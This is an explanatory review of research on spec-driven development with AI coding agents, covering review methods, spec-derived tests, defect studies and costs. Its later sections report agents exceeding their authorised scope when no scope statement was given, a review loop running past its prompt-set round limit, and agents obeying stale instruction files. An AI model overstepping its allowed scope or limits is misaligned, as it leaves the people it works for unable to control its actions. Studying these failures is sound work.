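*Cross-Context Review* (Song, 2026) tested whether Claude reviews its work better in a fresh session than in the one that produced it. Song planted 150 errors in 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts that Claude had written, then scored each review with F1, which combines the share of errors found with the share of complaints that were correct. A review in a fresh session scored 28.6%, compared with 21.7% for a second review in the original session. A single review in the original session scored 27.1%, and its difference from the fresh session could be due to chance. So a second review is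 better done in a fresh session, but the study didn't show that a first review is.

The types of error matter more here than the averages. In fresh sessions, Claude found 48% of the factual errors, but only 19% of the missing functions and 13% of the errors about how something would work in its intended setting. A reader of the export's spec would have similar difficulty noticing a missing rule about postcodes. Newer models probably find more errors, but the ranking of the three types may well stay the same.

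*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) reports a second experiment with the same planted errors, this time adding reviewers from other companies. One review by Claude and one by a different model together found 56.7% of the errors, compared with 42.7% for two fresh reviews by Claude. However, the mixed pair was not significantly better than two reviews by the strongest of the other models, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer. A cheaper model from another company did no better than Claude alone. Both of Song's papers are single-author preprints, and Song excluded one run after finding that its records were unreliable.

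Sion and April tested verifiers that write tests instead of comments. Claude Sonnet 5.5 built three small services, including a room-booking system, from precise specs and wrote its own tests. Fresh sessions of the same model then wrote tests, first from the spec alone and then from the spec and the code. The researchers compared both sets of tests by running them on versions of the services with 46 planted faults.

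| Who wrote the tests | Planted faults detected |
|---|---|
| The agent that built the program | 85.1% |
| The same model in a fresh session | 95.4% |
| A model from another company, GPT-5.5 | 85.1% |

The agent had built several subtle rules correctly but never tested them, so its tests would not have failed if a later change broke those rules. The fresh session added many of the missing tests. GPT-5.5 did not, perhaps because it did less work, using a little over half as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The experiment used only one pair of models, so it can't separate the effect of a different company from the effect of a difference in ability.

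The experiment shows that fresh sessions produce more complete tests, but it could not test whether they catch shared errors, because all the programs that the agent built were correct.

The tests also had to be checked. The researchers' software ran some of them incorrectly, so 282 failed on every program, and the problem became clear when the building agent objected to the results. Even after the fix, a rule blocking release after any failed test would have stopped 8 of 15 correct programs.

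Zietsman tested reviewers on the kind of error that neither a fresh session nor a different model is likely to find. They examined short programs that broke a professional convention, without any spec that stated it. One program allowed an external cause of injury as a patient's principal diagnosis, which a medical coding standard forbids. Four AI systems reviewed it five times each and missed the error every time. Another program swapped the fuel reserves for jet and piston aircraft. Claude asserted in all five runs that the swapped values were the official rule, while Gemini caught the mistake every time. A different model can therefore help when it happens to have learned the convention.

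Tests written from the correct rules caught every fault, but the comparison was unfair here because the person who planted the faults also aimed the tests at them. Zietsman calls the trials contrived, but they are still useful for thinking about the export because the sales team's habit of skipping the founder's relatives, unlike the medical rule, is not published.

### Tests made from the spec

Each EARS criterion specifies a condition and a result, so an agent can turn it into a test. If the test fails, the program's behavior does not match the criterion.

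The closest experiments used formats other than EARS. In *Specification Grounding Drives Test Effectiveness for LLM Code* (2026), one model wrote a program from a short ticket, and another wrote tests for it. The tester received either the spec as a list of rules, with instructions to write one test per rule, or only the ticket, with instructions to cover edge cases. Tests based on the spec worked better. When the spec was an ordinary paragraph, the tester still caught 27 of 30 faults, which suggests that the information mattered more than the layout. If so, EARS may help people notice vague wording more than it helps models write tests.

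Writing tests without looking at the code avoids copying the code's mistakes. In *From Business Requirements to Test Assertions*, Ma (2026) gave five models only a business requirement for each of ten real bugs in a Java library and asked them to state the correct result. Their answers agreed more closely with the requirements than with the program. But Ma had written each requirement by hand from the repaired code, so it already described the correct behaviour. An agent that guesses a requirement and writes tests from that guess doesn't have this information.

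### What each remedy can detect

The remedies differ mainly in what they compare, and that determines which faults in the export they could find.

| Remedy | What it compares | What it can detect | What it would miss in the export |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer in a fresh session | A document with the code and general knowledge | Unsupported claims, vague criteria, untested rules | That she wants deleted customers in the file |
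| Reviewer using a different model | The same | Errors that one model makes and another doesn't | The sales team's unwritten exceptions |
| Tests made from EARS sentences | The program with each criterion | Code that departs from the spec | A wrong criterion, or a case with no criterion |
| Automated contradiction checks | Requirements and documents with each other | Demands that can't all hold, undefined terms | A guess that all the documents repeat |
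| Held-out tests | The program with tests the agent never saw | Gaming, and features that fail together | Anything the author of the tests didn't know |

Some tools combine scripted checks with AI review. One of them, spec-first, is a set of commands for coding agents. It runs a script to confirm that every file and line cited in a spec exists, then has an agent with no chat history review the spec against the code. In the maker's example, someone asks for a simple to-do list. The reviewer removes drag-and-drop reordering because nobody asked for it, but adds a rule, also unrequested, that the app must reject items with empty titles. Most people would welcome the rule, but the reviewer has no better evidence of the person's wishes than the agent that wrote the draft has.

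### A disagreement does not show who is right

Suppose the export's spec leaves out deleted customers but the code includes them. A consistency check will find the mismatch, and the usual repair is to make the code follow the spec. If the head of sales needs those customers, the repair makes a correct program wrong. The check can't prevent this because it has no information about which version she would choose.

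When a generated test fails in the benchmark *TestSuiteBench* (2026), an AI judge must decide whether the test checked for something the spec doesn't require, the spec omitted the behaviour or described it ambiguously, the spec contradicted the correct behaviour, or the test never ran properly. The judge can attempt this because the benchmark has a reference program whose behaviour counts as correct. A team building something new has no reference program, so someone must decide what counts as correct. Agarwal and colleagues found that practitioners described checking the code against the spec mainly when they finished a change. By then the agent may have built a good deal on whichever version of correct behaviour it chose.

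An AI reviewer can at least ask about the parts of a spec it finds unclear. In Sion and April's experiment, verifiers that started from the spec raised at least one open question about it in 91.1% of runs. For one service, some asked whether an empty payment key was valid, which the researchers had deliberately left unclear. None asked whether an administrator may read everyone's documents, which is a question of policy.

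Held-out tests can reflect a person's wishes more closely if they come from that person instead of the spec. Before anyone builds the export, the head of sales could take ten accounts and mark which ones belong in the file, without having to define a customer. If she excluded the founder's sister and the export included her, the test would fail, even if the spec, the code and the agent's own tests all agreed. An agent could make the exercise more useful by choosing accounts on which sensible definitions differ, such as one with no orders, one belonging to an employee and one that had been deleted. Nobody in these studies tried this, and it would cover only the kinds of account on the list. But it asks her to recognise cases, which she can do, instead of finding the fault in a definition that reads well.

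## Whether specified work turns out better, and at what cost

A spec that passes all these checks is worth writing only if it improves the finished software enough to justify the work of drafting, reading and updating it. The most convincing test would be to give similar teams the same jobs, let only half of them write specs, and follow the software for a year or more. The studies published so far are smaller or less direct, and Agarwal and colleagues describe the evidence for the toolmakers' claims as limited.

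### Better specs in busier projects

Claudino and colleagues compared the quality of specs with the state of the software in open-source projects. They searched GitHub in April 2026 and kept 114 repositories in which people had written specs to guide an AI agent. They scored each repository's specs, plans and task lists on ten qualities, such as whether the requirements are unambiguous, consistent and verifiable. Seven come from ISO/IEC/IEEE 29148, an international standard for requirements, and the other three concern how specs, plans and tasks work together. A repository could earn up to 3 points for each quality, or 30 in all.

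They then collected each project's history from GitHub and ran SonarQube, a program that scans code for likely faults. The table gives the median for repositories with low, medium and high scores. The GitHub figures cover 109 repositories, and the SonarQube figures cover 100.

| Median | 18 points or fewer | 19 to 22 points | 23 points or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of commits that fix bugs | 20.4% | 20.0% | 11.8% |
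| Likely bugs per 1,000 lines | 0.248 | 0.278 | 0.235 |
| Likely security flaws per 1,000 lines | 0.178 | 0.274 | 0.092 |
| Complexity (separate paths through the code) per 1,000 lines | 162.3 | 161.7 | 137.2 |
| Contributors | 3 | 5.5 | 12.5 |
| Commits | 439 | 917.5 | 942 |

The projects with the best specs spent a much smaller share of their commits on bug fixes. But they also had four times as many contributors as the projects with the worst specs, and a dozen people can review and test far more than three can. A larger project may also write better specs because it has more people to coordinate. Claudino and colleagues did not adjust for the number of contributors or any other difference between the projects, and they present the associations as hypotheses to test.

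The middle group is another reason for caution. If better specs steadily reduced faults, this group should fall between the other two, but it had about the same share of bug fixes as the bottom group and a slightly higher rate of likely bugs per line. Across all the repositories, the rank correlation between a project's score and its share of bug fixes was −0.21, so score rank accounts for only about 4% of the variation in bug-fix rank. Scores were most consistently associated with complexity, and the results for bugs and security flaws were mixed.

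The share of bug fixes is also an imperfect measure of quality. Claudino and colleagues counted commits whose messages begin with a label such as "fix:" or "hotfix", so the share depends on how developers word their commit messages. A project that adds features quickly will have a low share even if it fixes as many bugs as any other. Multiplying the medians in the table gives about 111 bug fixes for a typical project in the top group and 90 for one in the bottom group. This estimate is rough because the two medians may come from different projects, but it doesn't suggest that the top group had fewer bugs to fix.

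The larger problem for the incompleteness thesis is that completeness is only one of the ten qualities scored, and it is judged against the scope the spec itself states. A spec for the export button could earn full marks without mentioning the founder's relatives, because the scorers would find nothing in the repository showing that the sales team leaves them out. The study relates only the total score to the outcomes, so it can't show whether completeness matters more than, for example, tidy section headings. Because every repository had specs, the study compares good specs with poor ones and doesn't show what happens without any.

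Hill (2026) used a much larger sample, 88,052 pull requests in 119 open-source repositories, in *Does spec-driven development reduce defects?* But as Agarwal and colleagues explain, Hill identifies spec-driven work by signs in each pull request, such as a linked issue, a reference to a design document, or structured requirements in the description. A developer who fixes a bug by hand and links the bug report shows one of these signs without having written a spec, while someone who uses Spec Kit but commits directly to the main branch, without a pull request, shows none of them. Hill's study is therefore about the older practice of documenting changes, and its results can't be applied to AI-drafted specs.

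### Small trials with and without a spec

A controlled trial can avoid some of these problems by giving people the same code with and without a spec. InfoQ's *When Spec-Driven Development Pays Off* describes one with five experienced reviewers and two small banking services written by AI models. Each reviewer examined both services, one with only a list of its functions and the other with an approved spec and design containing 20 numbered rules. One rule, for example, was that a failed transfer must leave both accounts unchanged. One service broke the rules in 11 known ways and the other in 10.

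| Average per review | With the spec | Without the spec |
|---|---|---|
| Known faults found | 52.5% | 51.8% |
| Findings tied to a particular rule | 81% | 0% |
| Time | 48.4 minutes | 26.7 minutes |
| Confidence, out of 5 | 4.2 | 3.4 |

The spec made the review much slower and didn't help people find more faults. It did let reviewers say which rule a fault broke, whereas those without it often couldn't tell whether some behaviour was intended. Reviewers without the spec inevitably cited no rules, since they hadn't seen them, but being able to cite a rule is useful to a bank that has to explain its decisions to an auditor. In 90 reviews of the same services, AI models also found about 38% of the faults both with and without the spec.

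Five reviewers are too few for a firm conclusion. All five took longer with the spec, but even if the spec made no difference to speed, all five would be slower or all five would be faster in 1 trial out of 16. The trial could also have missed a real improvement in finding faults. The reviewers were not allowed to run the code, so the trial can't show whether a spec helps people test a program.

The same article reports experiments on writing code. A weaker model had to build a banking service that obeyed the 20 rules. Its pass rate was 23.8% both when it went straight to code and when one prompt asked for a spec followed by code. The pass rate rose to 45% when the model wrote the spec first and built from it in a separate step. A strong model, which already did nearly everything right, gained only about two percentage points from the spec. There were only four runs, so the weaker model's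 gain could be due to chance. The separate step also gave the model a second pass at the problem, which could explain some of the gain.

On easier jobs, most of the gain came from thinking before coding. The article compared three approaches with two strong models on ten kinds of single-function task. The models succeeded 59% of the time when they wrote the code directly, 92% when they wrote a spec first, and 95% when they reasoned about edge cases without writing a spec. This resembles the suggestion that people benefit mainly from working out their goals, although here the models did the thinking. In both sets of tasks the rules were known beforehand, so neither could test whether writing a spec uncovers unknown rules.

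Two other studies add little on this question. Tanaka, Igaki and colleagues (2026) introduced spec-driven development in a university course with 14 students, too few to detect anything but a very large difference in quality. In *Spec Kit Agents* (2026), Taghavi and Bhavani added automatic steps to Spec Kit that look up information and validate the work at each stage. Abdo and Brom report that they evaluated this system on 32 features. Such an evaluation is mainly useful for improving Spec Kit, while a team deciding between Spec Kit and an ordinary request needs a comparison of those two.

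### One engineer in place of four

The most favourable results come from a large Brazilian bank, Itaú Unibanco. *One Developer Is All You Need* (Vilas Boas, Pinto and colleagues, 2026) describes how one engineer built five features of the bank's digital signature platform in August and September 2025. AI agents helped to work out the requirements, write the specs and produce the code. The bank had planned for four people to spend six three-week sprints on the work. The engineer finished in three sprints and accepted 90% of the AI-written code without changing its structure. All 113 integration tests, which check that parts of the system work together, passed. One defect turned up in final testing and none after release.

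These figures are less informative than they look. The bank's release process enforced test results and coverage, so the work partly had to pass tests to count as finished, and the agents had written those tests. The paper also reports a cut of more than 85% in direct staffing costs. The original plan was four people for six sprints, and using one person for three sprints cuts staff time by 87.5%. The reported saving therefore comes almost entirely from the comparison with that plan, and if the plan was too generous, the saving is overstated.

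The bank also changed its team size, tools and workflow at once, and no comparable engineer did the job with the same agents but without specs. The study therefore can't separate the effect of the specs from that of the agents or the engineer. Vilas Boas and colleagues do provide evidence on what a spec needs. They consider its quality the most important influence on what the agents produced. The most frequent cause of rework was older systems' undocumented rules about how other programs must communicate with them.

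The engineer had over eight years of experience, four of them with the bank's technology and business. Vilas Boas and colleagues argue that this knowledge substituted for the checking that the missing teammates would have done. Their account fits the incompleteness thesis well. The specs were detailed enough to direct the agents, but they left out facts that nobody had recorded, and the project depended on a person who could recognise when the result was wrong. A newcomer with the same tools might have had very different results over the three sprints.

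### Where the time and tokens go

Agarwal and colleagues quote a Reddit post by a team that had used specs for months and compared them with direct requests. The spec-driven runs typically used two to three times as many tokens and took about twice as long. The team concluded, "We couldn't prove it improved the code." This is one team's account, and failing to prove an improvement doesn't show that there was none. But after months of extra work, the team had an incentive to find one.

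A little arithmetic shows when such a spec could save tokens. Suppose the team discards each failed attempt and tries again, with the same chance of success every time. An agent that succeeds with probability *p* needs 1/*p* attempts on average. If a spec-driven attempt uses 2.5 times as many tokens and succeeds with probability *q*, it saves tokens only when

2.5 / *q* < 1 / *p*, or *q* > 2.5*p*.

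If direct requests work 30% of the time, attempts with a spec would have to work more than 75% of the time to save tokens. If direct requests work at least 40% of the time, no spec could save tokens by raising the success rate. A spec can therefore save tokens this way only on jobs that the agent usually fails. The better argument for specs is that they save people's time, which usually costs a company more than tokens.

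Measurements and first-hand accounts differ on how much time specs save. Many of the practitioners Agarwal and colleagues interviewed said that more planning led to less rework and review later. One doubted that delivery was any faster, because checking the code took as long as before. Another complained that planning used 80% of the tokens. Those who paid for their own tokens were the most concerned about this, which makes sense when the savings go to whoever maintains the software later.

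Writing code now takes so little time in some projects that a spec can't shorten it by much. OrangeLoops, a software company, used Spec Kit with Claude Code in early 2026 to build a server program and a first version of a mobile app. According to its *Spec-Driven Development with AI*, the agent generated the code for 195 tasks in about two hours, but testing, debugging, review and other work to make the result stable took four days. If those were eight-hour days, a spec that halved the coding time would save one hour, while one that cut the later work by a tenth would save more than three. The company had no version built without a spec, so its figures don't show which of these savings it got.

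Reviewing the documents by machine also uses many tokens. In the four projects for which Abdo and Brom recovered reports, their reviewer agent used at least 11.7 million tokens on 20 documents, or almost 600,000 per document. In three projects, the reviewer used about half of its tokens to reread documents after a report had found no fault serious enough to block the work. Skipping all those repeat reviews would save tokens but let through the few blocking faults they found.

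Most practitioners in the study by Agarwal and colleagues nevertheless said that specs made agents more reliable. They described better code, less debugging, and longer tasks that needed less supervision. A few saw no such benefit, and one thought direct requests worked much better. Even the satisfied practitioners could not separate the effect of specs from that of better models, because anyone who adopted specs in late 2025 and compared results a year later had probably changed models several times. One participant attributed most of the improvement to the models.

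### Whether the agent does what the spec requires

The document can bring these benefits only if the agent follows it. Abdo and Brom summarise an experiment on this from *Overeager Coding Agents* (Qu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). Claude Code, running the GLM-4.6 model, carried out harmless tasks in 76 pairs of scenarios. The two versions in each pair differed only in whether the request ended with a short statement of what the agent was authorised to do and what was out of scope. The agent never exceeded the request when the statement was included, but did so in 13 of 76 runs (17.1%) when it was removed.

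This is a large effect for a few lines of text, and it is among the best evidence that writing something down changes what an agent does. Whoever writes the statement has to know where the boundary lies, though. The head of sales could easily tell the agent to leave the customer records themselves unchanged, but she couldn't rule out a side effect she had never imagined. Qu and colleagues warn that a test which states the scope in the prompt measures whether an agent can match the text, not whether it can work out the boundary alone.

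Agents do less well when they have many instructions to follow. *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark also described by Abdo and Brom, tests whether agents follow instructions about which files they may change, what order to work in, which tools to use, how to check the result and what to report. The best system complied with 70.1% of the individual demands, but only 19.0% of tasks passed every scored item. The second figure is lower partly because a single failure fails the whole task. A system with a 70.1% chance of meeting each of five independent demands would meet all five only about 17% of the time.

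The two results are compatible. Qu's statement was short, came at the end of the request and concerned one thing, whereas ANCHOR's demands covered the whole way of working. A typical Spec Kit spec, at well over a thousand words, is more like ANCHOR's demands. If every extra demand is another chance to fail, some of the detail that AI drafting adds could make the finished work less faithful to the spec as a whole. Neither study tested this directly. Researchers could test it by giving agents the same ten important requirements alone and inside a much longer document.

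Abdo and Brom's own workflow combined a long spec with short instructions for each task. The agent carrying out each task received only that task, a list of the files it could change and a fixed paragraph about scope. Their checks found only one undeclared change in 288 completed tasks, though the agent also broke other rules, for example by rewriting code nobody had asked it to touch. Abdo and Brom never ran the workflow without the scope paragraph, so they can't attribute the low number of undeclared changes to it.

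People also departed from the documents. The spec for one of the book projects allowed changes to the book only through planned tasks, but Abdo and Brom edited the book themselves while the agent was working, once in a chapter that the agent was also changing.

Rules are more dependable when software enforces them. Dhruv, Knobbe and colleagues (2026) studied pairs of agents that wrote and reviewed scientific software in a loop. According to Abdo and Brom, loops exceeded their limits when those limits appeared only in the prompt, and one reached 67 rounds against a limit of 30. If a data export must never show customers' details to interns, an access check that blocks the download protects the company better than a sentence in the spec. The sentence is still useful because somebody has to decide on the rule before anyone can enforce it.

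### Implementation drift and spec decay

A program can differ from its spec for two reasons. In implementation drift, the agent departs from the spec while building. In spec decay, the code changes later and nobody updates the spec. Agarwal and colleagues give the example of a spec that requires a login session to expire after 30 minutes. It would be implementation drift if the agent built a 60-minute limit, and spec decay if the team later decided on 60 minutes and changed only the code.

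Most interviewees had seen code and specs diverge. Those who reported implementation drift were mostly tool users. Reddit users who encountered it blamed the model or their own instructions, and then wrote down conventions they had previously left unsaid. People who saw spec decay blamed specs that were incomplete or not linked to each other. Some then limited their specs, and others linked them. Automatic checks helped only partly. One tool maker's command for verifying code against the spec worked about half the time.

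From public repositories, Agarwal and colleagues collected 5,979 pull requests that changed a spec, and 81.2% of them also changed code. This figure doesn't measure how common spec decay is, because the sample excludes pull requests that changed the code but left the spec untouched. Measuring spec decay would require starting from code changes and checking whether any spec still describes the old behaviour.

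Outdated specifications may do more harm with agents than with human programmers, because agents tend to trust what they read. In *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents*, Xu and Wu (2026) tested this with a project's standing instruction files. Abdo and Brom report that in 320 runs with Claude Code and a similar agent from OpenAI, the agents followed the outdated file instead of the existing code in 90.1% of the choices they made without a corrective instruction.

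Specs may well have the same effect, and an outdated spec can do more damage when agents are better at following it. Suppose the head of sales asks for deleted customers to be included after all, and a developer changes the code without editing the spec. Months later, an agent that reads the old spec while adding a column could remove those customers again.

A spec's upkeep depends partly on what it contains. Agarwal and colleagues argue that implementation detail makes a spec go out of date sooner, since developers often rename or rearrange code without changing what the program does. A sentence about who may download customer records can remain true for years, while one that names the function that creates the download file may be wrong within a week. Keeping only the first kind would reduce the upkeep.

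A team can also avoid upkeep by discarding the whole spec. Piskala suggests that a spec used only for the initial build suits prototypes and one-off features, which don't justify continued maintenance. He advises teams to consider maintaining specs for long-lived code. The riskiest choice is to stop updating a spec but leave it in the project for agents to read.

### When a spec is likely to repay its cost

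InfoQ recommends specs for difficult work with many rules that must all hold, particularly when the model is capable but still makes mistakes. Its experiments support this only weakly, but the reasoning is sound. A model that already does a job well has little to gain from a spec, as the strong model's two-point improvement suggests. Better models should therefore make specs unnecessary for some jobs, though teams may also give those models larger jobs, where specs are useful again.

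The harm a mistake would do matters just as much. Suppose a spec for the export takes 40 minutes of people's time and lowers the chance of a serious mistake from 30% to 10%. If the mistake would take an hour to fix, the spec saves only 12 minutes on average and isn't worth writing. If it would take two eight-hour days, the spec saves more than three hours. Ten later updates of ten minutes each would bring the time spent on the spec to 2 hours and 20 minutes, which is still less than it saves. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why many practitioners skip specs for small repairs and why some write them whenever a failure would do serious harm.

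A spec also needs an author or reader who knows the facts it depends on. The engineer at Itaú had that knowledge, but undocumented rules still caused rework. When people don't yet know what they want, they may learn more from an early version of the program than from a spec that takes the same effort. One developer interviewed by Claudino and colleagues questioned detailed planning early in a project, when people just want to get something running. Another recalled rebuilding large parts of a system because nobody had stated its constraints. Both can be right, since a constraint on the whole system is harder to revise after the program is built than a preference about a report's layout.

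Organisations that have to justify their software to a regulator have a further reason to write specs, even if specs don't help reviewers find more faults. A spec gives them a record of which rule a fault broke and who approved that rule. The record is valuable only if the approval was genuine, which it isn't if an agent gave it in a person's name.

For the export button, running every step of Spec Kit would probably take more work than it saves. A short spec could still be worthwhile if it states who may download the file, what the file is for, whether it includes deleted customers, and which existing data the agent must not change. A mistake in any of these could harm customers or mislead the company, and a person can settle them in a few minutes. The spec doesn't need to set the column order, which can wait until the head of sales opens the file.
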